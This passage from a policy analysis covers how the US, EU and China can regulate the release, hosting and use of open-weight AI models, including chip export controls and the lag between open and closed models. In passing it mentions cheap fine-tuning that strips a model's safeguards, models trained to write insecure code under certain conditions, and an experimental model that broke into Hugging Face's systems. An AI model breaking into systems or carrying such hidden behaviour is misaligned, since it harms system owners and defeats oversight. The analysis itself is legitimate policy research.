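The argument has a respectable basis. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, federal courts treated source code as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies selling records of doctors' prescriptions, the Supreme Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech. Weights are information, and researchers study them to learn how models work. A licence requirement would also be a prior restraint, a limit imposed before publication, which American courts distrust more than almost any other limit on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national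 security.

The reply is that nobody reads weights. A programmer can learn how to do something by reading source code, but she learns nothing from a file of a trillion numbers until a machine runs it. No person chose those numbers, either, because the training process set them. On this view, a rule on releasing weights regulates a working device in the form of a file.

American courts can uphold restrictions on things that are both expressive and functional. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but let the government restrict it because the law was aimed at what the program did. Such a law must serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. This test constrains governments, but they often meet it. The Supreme Court assumed that a similar test applied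 when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok in January 2025, and it gave considerable weight to the government's national-security judgment.

None of these cases involved model weights. A court that followed *Corley* would probably give weights some protection but still allow some restrictions on release. A rule limited to models shown to be capable of attacking power grids would be much more likely to survive than one covering every model above a certain size. The government would almost certainly lose a challenge to a rule adopted because officials disliked a model's political answers.

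Under the test, the government must also show that its rule would do some good. In 1979, a judge temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An American developer whose model is no better than one already available from Hangzhou could likewise argue that blocking its release would achieve little, and the government would have to explain what it gained by restricting only the American model.

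Foreign developers can't make this argument themselves. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American who wants to download their models might still have a First Amendment claim, because the Court recognised in 1965 that people have a right to receive foreign publications.

### What the European Union requires

European law doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing model weights. The AI Act sets duties for the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. Giving a model away can count as putting it on the market if the provider does so as part of a business. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP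 and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

Providers have four basic duties:

| Duty | Does it apply to open models? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Not normally |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Not normally |
| Have a policy for complying with European copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes |

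The Act also requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, but normally waives this for open models too. Waiving the documentation requirements makes some sense, since a developer who publishes the weights and explains the architecture has already disclosed much of what a customer needs. The case for waiving the representative is weaker, because regulators will find foreign companies with no European office the hardest to reach, and the waiver removes one of the few contacts they would have had.

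To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model, along with information about the model's architecture and usage. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or that cut off users above a certain size. Meta's licence for Llama requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so Llama doesn't qualify despite its public weights. A developer who charges for the model also loses the exemption.

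The more important limit on the open-source exemption is that it does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the Chinese compute threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

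A provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold isn't as capable as the threshold implies. The Commission can also designate a model below it, based on factors such as its parameter count, its test results and how many businesses use it. Developers therefore can't rely on staying just below the threshold.

Several of these duties are hard to apply to an open model. Protecting weights from theft is useful only before release. A provider can report only the incidents it hears about, and Alibaba won't normally hear what someone does with Qwen on a private server. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but an open developer can do little more than delete its own page for the model.

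Most derivatives fall outside the rules. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes.

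This test is practical because regulators couldn't supervise 170,000 versions of Qwen. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. A few hours of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards using far less than a third of the original training compute, so the person who does it doesn't become a provider under this test. The original developer has to consider this risk in advance instead.

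The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which would mainly affect the Act by delaying its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The proposal leaves the open-source exemption and the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged, though the Commission can adjust the threshold separately.

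Foreign providers face the same fines, but the Commission will find it much easier to collect them from Mistral or Google than from a Chinese laboratory that earns nothing in Europe. The first list of companies that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for these duties, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers, and Meta had refused to sign.

### One model under three systems

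Suppose a company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Like most recent large models, it uses only part of itself at a time, with 50 billion parameters active for each token. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training takes

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Test | Threshold | The model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: parameters | 2 trillion | 2.5 trillion | Over |
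| China: compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁴ | Under |
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁴ | Over |
| EU: systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁴ | Just under |
| US: published weights | None | n/a | No licence |

If the company is in Hangzhou, it has to register before publishing, and under the draft it would later need an automatic licence. It could avoid the parameter test by building the model with 1.9 trillion parameters instead, still with 50 billion active. Training would take the same amount of computing, and the model would probably be only slightly worse, but the rule would still apply if the model ranked high enough.

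If the company is in San Francisco, it can publish the weights without asking the federal government. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, but its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, so it wouldn't cover this model.

If the company offers the model in Europe under an MIT licence, it needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, wherever it's based. But the model's training compute is only 10²⁴ FLOP below the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission's guidelines also count compute from later stages of training. Reinforcement learning takes about two operations per active parameter to generate each token and another six to train on it, or 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for this model. At that rate, 2.5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would bring the model to the threshold. The company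 could then lose the open-source exemption even if the model's size and licence stayed the same.

How regulators count compute matters even more. Multiplying by all 2.5 trillion parameters instead of the 50 billion in use would give 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above every compute threshold in the table. That figure would overstate the compute used, because most of the parameters are not used for any given token.

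A European who modifies the model would become a provider only if the modification used more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the model on another 10 trillion tokens. The tax office's letter-writing model took 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/625,000 of that amount.

### When the authors live in several countries

Now suppose that the company has engineers in Hangzhou, Singapore and San Francisco, and a research partner in Paris.

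China's rule applies to the technology, so where the work happens matters more than the engineers' nationality. If the Hangzhou team trains the model and sends it to Singapore for colleagues to upload, the export occurs when the weights leave China, so the company can't avoid the rule by uploading from abroad. If the Singapore team trains the model on local chips, Beijing can control only what the Hangzhou engineers contribute, such as unpublished code. The draft would also allow automatic licensing for joint research that uses foreign resources.

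Moving the company abroad wouldn't necessarily avoid these controls either. Rong argues that the Manus case pushed Beijing towards them. An owner must now register before transferring listed technology to a foreign company or selling control of it to one. Separate rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July, cover what Chinese companies do with their shares and staff abroad.

In the United States, the export-control exemption for published information applies regardless of the authors' nationality. Nationality matters before publication, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in San Francisco as an export to that colleague's country. No special control on weights is now in force. If the Commerce Department reinstated one without exempting employees, laboratories might need licences for many of their own researchers, since about two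 thirds of researchers at American laboratories took their first degree abroad.

European law regulates a model's provider, regardless of where its authors live. When several organisations build a model together, the Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though this depends on the case. For Covenant-72B, the provider would most likely be Covenant AI, whose staff chose the design and the training text, rather than the 70 or so participants who lent their machines.

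## Rules on hosting, use and chips after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall every copy. But people still need somewhere to download them and enough hardware to run them, and many of these people work for organisations that obey the law. A state can therefore regulate the websites that host models, the organisations that use them, the cloud companies that run them and the firms that sell chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage where a few companies handle most of the activity.

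### Hosting platforms

Most people get open models from a few websites. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris, so it has to follow both American and European law. Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosts code and some models. Alibaba owns ModelScope, which must follow Chinese law. If the US government banned Alibaba's Qwen models, it could make Hugging Face and GitHub delete their copies, but Alibaba could still offer the models on ModelScope to anyone who can reach the site.

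Western law gives platforms little reason to remove a model just because it is dangerous. Hosting a model isn't illegal in the United States or Europe solely because it could help a hacker, so platforms there mostly remove models under their own policies. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users upload, though copyright owners can still demand removals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content and explain removals to the uploader, and hosts that knowingly leave illegal content up can become liable. Chinese law is stricter and requires platforms to stop banned content from spreading and report it to the authorities.

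In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image models, handled several controversial uploads. They explain that models are unusually hard to moderate because a model can contain illegal material learned in training and can also be put to many uses. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but can't check everything a model might produce. Platforms have responded with automated checks, licences that forbid certain uses, and limits on access. Hugging Face, for example, lets an uploader "gate" a model, so that people must log in and accept conditions before downloading it.

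One of the best-known removals came in June 2022, after Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, uploaded a language model to Hugging Face. He had trained it on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, many of them racist. The company first restricted downloads and then disabled them, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. The instructions for a popular program that runs models at home later included directions to a torrent and a note that Hugging Face had shut the model down. A torrent has no central host that can be ordered to remove the file, because the people sharing it send pieces to one another.

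Removed models can also reappear on other platforms. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face.

A platform can catch exact copies of a model by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check misses fine-tuned or compressed copies. Comparing the weights themselves would work better, since a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its original, but it takes much more computing. The platform would have to pay for that computing, and it might remove some users' harmless models by mistake.

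GitHub has had to remove code because of government sanctions. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. GitHub took down the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code for teaching and research. After the Treasury clarified in September that Americans could share the code, GitHub restored the original. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no authority to sanction the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could alter or control. A court might reason similarly about weights that anyone can copy, though the ruling concerned programs running on a blockchain.

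MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks removal is still worth ordering for models that fail a safety assessment. He says people would have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a big American cloud, and US law reaches both. This is too strong, because people can also download models by torrent. But he also argues that a ban would drive a model underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't use it, much as gun laws reduce harm although some people break them. That argument is convincing if the danger comes from thousands of casual users, but less so if it comes from a few skilled attackers, who will probably find a copy.

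### Bans on government use

A government has much more control over what its own staff use. On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order became public in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order covers 102 agencies, although there was no public evidence that any of them had been using DeepSeek.

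The order applies only to DeepSeek and its affiliates, so an agency could switch to Qwen or Kimi without violating it. It also exempts national security systems. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that under the 2018 law behind the order, DHS can exclude suppliers only for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence make that decision for their own agencies.

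Most of the risks that DHS listed concern DeepSeek's own service. It warned that the app collects personal information, that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that the Chinese authorities have broad powers to access them. None of this applies to an agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. Loading a model in some older file formats can run hidden code, and a developer could train a model to write insecure programs in certain situations. But the order treats a copy on an isolated government server the same way as an app that sends every question to DeepSeek's servers in China.

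The order's hardest clause to apply covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) quotes a BBC report on the question of whether this means only products that call a DeepSeek model or also any app whose programmer used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Services such as OpenRouter can also send a customer's request to a DeepSeek model unintentionally on the customer's part. An agency might therefore break the order without knowing it, and someone has to investigate each product. Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days, but if that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register.

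Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Federal contractors are the main exception. The regulation governing these orders, available on GovInfo, binds organisations outside the government only when an order applies to them as contractors or subcontractors. After an earlier order against the software company Acronis, an article in the National Law Review advised contractors to check whether they sold or used its products, and said the rules left unclear what counted as prohibited "use". A company with one federal contract may decide it's easier to drop DeepSeek altogether, so the order could affect more businesses than it legally binds.

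The US Commerce Department, the Navy and New York State had already restricted DeepSeek in 2025, according to *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026). Virginia barred people from using it over the state's wireless networks, and South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers. None of them needed to trace copies of the weights, because each was controlling its own devices and networks.

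### Sanctions and wider bans

A ban on government use can lead to a general ban. In 2017 DHS told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and in 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. The 2024 ban also stopped updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek's weights, however, works just as well without further contact with DeepSeek. The Commerce Department's power over Kaspersky rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so a ban on weights under the same law could conflict with its exemption for informational materials.

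The US government has considered adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Commerce added seven companies to the list in November, but DeepSeek was not among them.

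The US Entity List restricts what others can send to a company, so Americans could still download DeepSeek's weights if the Commerce Department listed it. When Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, Google had to stop supplying its own apps for new Huawei phones, but Huawei could still use the open-source version of Android. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to get American chips and software, and so to train its next model.

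Treasury sanctions could go further by prohibiting Americans from doing business with DeepSeek. In October, China's commerce ministry objected to the DHS order and to recent American sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry did not name the companies. Sanctions would probably deter American banks and cloud companies from dealing with a developer, but it's unclear whether downloading a free file would count as doing business with it.

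Some American politicians want to ban Chinese models directly. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, and the idea returned in summer 2026 during the dispute over distillation. American companies quickly objected. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes letters that two groups sent in July. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies argued that open models strengthen competition. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. They called a ban "a tax on intelligence" because foreign competitors would still have the models.

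These companies have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Schnapper-Casteras works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI. But supporters of a ban would need to answer his questions about whether it would cover an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a version that an American start-up had improved and a European company now hosted. He also describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate after models it could use only through their developers' services refused to help. A ban would take such tools away from people defending computer networks, while attackers could ignore it.

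Schnapper-Casteras opposes a blanket ban on open models and would instead prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft, restrict access to chips, and let the government refuse to buy certain models. MacCarthy also opposes a blanket ban, but criticises the administration for apparently leaving open models out of its voluntary safety reviews. Regulators can't carry out his proposal to ban models that fail testing unless they test them.

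### Why large-scale use needs data centres

A free model can still be expensive to run. The previous section's example model, with 2.5 trillion parameters, takes up 1.25 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen chips could barely hold the weights and would have almost no room for the text being processed. Three servers with eight chips each would be enough, and would cost $72 an hour to rent at $3 an hour per chip.

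Serving many people takes far more. The number of chips needed is roughly

N = U × T × 2A / F

where U is the number of users, T is the number of tokens each of them uses per day, A is the number of active parameters and F is the number of useful operations a chip performs per day. This model has 50 billion active parameters. Suppose it has a million users who each use 10,000 tokens a day, and that each chip manages 40 trillion useful operations a second. That is a tenth of the rate assumed earlier for training, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. N is then about 290. If the users instead have AI agents working for them and use a million tokens each, N rises to about 29,000, which means a large data centre.

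Sharing hardware also makes each answer cheaper. A chip serving many people at once can fetch some of the model's weights from memory and use them for several requests, whereas a chip serving one person has to fetch the same weights for a single token.

Training the model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would require about 2,900 chips running for 90 days at 400 trillion useful operations a second each. A rule on hardware can therefore limit how many people use a published model and who can train the next one. It is much less likely to stop a criminal group that can pay $72 an hour and needs only one company willing to rent it the hardware.

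### Clouds and chips

American cloud companies offer popular open models as ready-made services. Amazon and Microsoft both added DeepSeek's R1 within two weeks of its release in January 2025. The US government could order them to withdraw a banned model, which would affect many customers at once. The cloud companies would lose some revenue, and start-ups that relied on the model would have to rewrite their products or pay for another model.

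It would be harder to stop a customer from renting just the chips and loading her own copy of the model. The cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips she uses, but it doesn't normally inspect her files. She could also use a cloud company in another country. MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem and thinks the answer is cooperation with China on a few shared dangers.

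Cloud services also gave Chinese developers a way around controls on chip exports. A developer in Hangzhou barred by American law from importing a chip might rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. The controls have since expanded to cover remote cloud computing, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department issued guidance meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through overseas affiliates, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

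Commerce tightened the rules again in November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and requires licences for five more countries. A week later, Commerce added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that selling them American technology now requires a licence, which officials will normally refuse. One of the seven is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

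American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, on suspicion that it had routed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The listing came 17 months after that. In it, Commerce cited only a significant risk that the companies would divert chips, and did not say that they had. Chinese developers can train and publish several models in the time an investigation like this takes.

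Commerce also has little control over chips that have already left the country. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* notes that American companies can't control what customers do with chips after selling them. The listing makes it harder for Megaspeed to buy more chips, but it doesn't stop the ones already in its data centres from running.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concedes that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but stresses that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model, which it attributes to better use of memory and synthetic data. The release doesn't prove that the controls failed, because with more chips DeepSeek might have released a stronger model or released one sooner. Schiffer is more moderate in Just Security (August 2026). He thinks that controls can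 buy time and impose real costs, especially on advanced chipmaking, but can't determine who leads in AI when people everywhere are adapting open models.

These controls reduce sales for Nvidia and its competitors, and they cause delays and paperwork for data centres in Southeast Asia, even when the data centres' customers have nothing to do with China. They don't affect someone in Ohio who runs DeepSeek on a server she already owns.

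### Talent or hardware?

People depend on fairly few companies to make, download and run strong open models, but those companies answer to different governments:

| What people need | Main suppliers | Where governments can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| A strong open base model | Thirteen developers | China (7), United States (5), European Union (1) |
| A place to download it | Hugging Face, GitHub, ModelScope | United States, European Union, China |
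| Rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) | United States, Taiwan |
| Machines that make the most advanced chips | ASML | Netherlands |

Cloud companies are less concentrated than open-model developers by one measure, the sum of their squared market shares. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 29, 20 and 13 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Their squared shares add up to 1,410, and the smaller companies add little. In Lambert and Brand's download data, Alibaba's share of about 46 percent adds more than 2,100 by itself. But the three leading cloud companies are all American, while American developers had only about 36 percent of the downloads. The US government could therefore affect more of the world's cloud computing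 than of its open models.

A government can use a concentrated market to control access only if customers can't go elsewhere. A customer Amazon turns away can rent computing power from Alibaba, and someone who can't find a model on Hugging Face can try ModelScope or a torrent. ASML is different because nobody else sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. A Chinese chipmaker that can't buy one has to use older machines or wait for a Chinese company to develop one.

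A government's control over a model's first release depends mainly on where the developers work, while its control after release depends on platforms and hardware. If every DeepSeek researcher moved to Canada, the models they had already published would run on the same chips as before, and Hugging Face could still take down its copies. Keeping talent at home therefore only helps a government influence models that have not yet been released.

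But the chip suppliers' strength also comes from clusters of talent. ASML's engineers and suppliers have spent decades learning to make machines that nobody else has matched, and much of what they know would be hard to write down. That makes chipmaking a better example of localised know-how than open-weight AI, where developers publish their results. Because ASML is Dutch, the United States can't control this chokepoint alone, and it has had to work with the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China.

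## What one country's restriction achieves when others keep releasing

A foreign developer can publish a model that a government forbids its own developers to release. The value of a release restriction therefore depends on how long it delays the model's publication.

### Calculating the delay

The replacement delay runs from the day a blocked model would have come out to the day somebody outside the rule's reach publishes an equally capable one. If the remaining suppliers would need t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on months to do that, the delay is

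D = min(t₁, t₂, t₃, …)

If one country blocks the release of an open-weight model, the fastest remaining supplier determines how long the public waits for an equal one. Suppose country A's best developer has finished a model, country B's best developer will publish an equal one in seven months, and volunteers pooling their computers could produce one in forty months. If country A blocks its developer's release, it delays public access to a model of that capability by seven months.

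| Countries that block the release | Who publishes first | Replacement delay |
|---|---|---|
| B only | A's developer | None |
| A only | B's developer | 7 months |
| A and B | Volunteers | 40 months |

B's rule causes no delay by itself, but it adds 33 months to the delay if A already has a rule. If a third country, C, has a developer twelve months behind A's and lets it publish, the two rules together delay release by twelve months instead of forty.

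The delay doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. If country A keeps its rule for ten years and country B stays seven months behind, the public gets each model seven months late.

Theft shortens long delays more than short ones. If there is a 2 percent chance each month that someone steals the blocked model and posts it online, the average delay falls from 40 months to about 28, but only from 7 months to 6.6. The rule can also change how fast other countries move. B's engineers may need longer if they had been learning from A's published weights. But B's developer may move faster if A's former users switch to it and their payments fund its next batch of chips.

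### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers can observe a replacement delay only if a government blocks a model, so they measure something similar, how long open models take to match closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

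AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. On one network of about 20 machines, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The simulated networks have no defenders, and AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

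Comparing models by capability alone leaves out price. A long attempt at one of these networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the four, but $85 would pay for 71 attempts with it, which for some purposes may be a good substitute for one attempt with a better model.

Other measurements give somewhat different lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. On Epoch AI's measure of general ability, open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found that the lag depends heavily on whether the test questions are public.

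The most recent comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
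|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Raschka | General index, when the weights came out | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 175 days (Ergo) |

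The difference between private and public benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. Developers can practise on public questions, or train on them by accident, and open developers may gain more from this. The lag also depends on the starting date, since laboratories may, as Raschka points out, have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

A lag of only months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Yet by December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's successor matched a closed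 Anthropic model from June in three new simulated networks. The two tests differ, so K3.1 Pro may not have improved as much as these results suggest. But closed models had made some of their largest gains in hacking ability that spring, and an open developer followed within months.

### From lag to delay

All these lags look backwards. They give the time since a closed model was as good as today's best open one, whereas a ministry needs to know how long open developers will take to match a model that exists now. Mozilla's figures allow a rough calculation of both. The best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and for open models it doubles every 3.9 months:

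Looking back: 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 = 4.4 months

Looking forward: 3.9 × log₂ 1.74 = 3.1 months

If open models are improving faster, the replacement delay is shorter than the published lag. I would not rely on the exact figure, because it assumes that both trends continue.

How long a country's rule would delay open models depends on which models it covers. If Washington stopped American developers from publishing models as strong as their best closed ones, most of these estimates suggest that an equally strong open model would appear within two to seven months. If Washington blocked Ergo, the best American open model, there would be no delay, because Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 27 days earlier, and Kimi scores 337 on Raschka's index to Ergo's 323.

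A Chinese restriction could achieve more, because Chinese developers lead in open models. Raschka puts the best Chinese and American open models about three months apart, based on how long closed models took to get from Ergo's score to Kimi's. American open developers may take longer. If they stay 175 days behind the closed frontier, as Ergo was, they will match K3.1 Pro in late February 2027, 111 days after its weights came out. A Chinese ban on that release would have delayed open models of that capability by a little under four months, unless a European or Korean developer matched it sooner.

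That estimate rests on a single pair of models. It may also be too low, because American open developers have relied on Chinese models for some of their releases and would probably slow down without new Chinese weights.

### The June order as a test

In June, the US government unintentionally tested something like a one-country restriction when its order led Anthropic to switch off two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order, which Khawam dates to 12 June, was not a rule about releasing models, but it immediately created demand for substitutes.

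According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any company could download and run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare describes all three as responses to the order, which could have affected only their timing and advertising, since a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train.

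None of this replaced Mythos 5 straight away. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model that AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, at least in the attacks it tested. Its weights came out on 4 November, 145 days after the order. If Commerce had kept the order in force, foreigners would have waited just under five months for a comparable model they could download. Commerce lifted the order within weeks, so the actual delay was much shorter.

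### The encryption controls of the 1990s

For most of the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, which foreigners could also write. American companies needed a licence to export it, and could easily sell abroad only products with short keys, usually 40 bits long. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit encryption for Americans and 40-bit encryption for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to try possible values and found a key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has 3 × 10²⁶ times as many values, far too many to try.

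The controls covered publishing as well as selling. Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to post the code of an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995. A federal appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but it withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, so the appeals court never issued a final ruling.

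Other programmers worked where American law didn't apply. Theo de Raadt ran OpenBSD, a free operating system, from Calgary because Canada did not restrict the export of freely published encryption software. The project took its encryption code from programmers in countries such as Argentina, Australia, Germany, Greece, Norway and Sweden. Americans could contribute to other parts of the system.

In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published a survey of encryption products that foreigners could buy without American permission. They counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Foreign buyers could therefore replace many American products immediately, and the export controls mainly reduced American companies' sales. In January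 2000, the US government let companies export most retail encryption products after a single review.

But while the controls lasted, millions of people abroad used the weak encryption that came with their browser, even though anyone who cared enough could get strong encryption. A rule that fails to keep software from determined people can still change what everyone else uses. Such a rule can also do damage after it ends. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites, including American ones, use the weak export keys that their software still supported.

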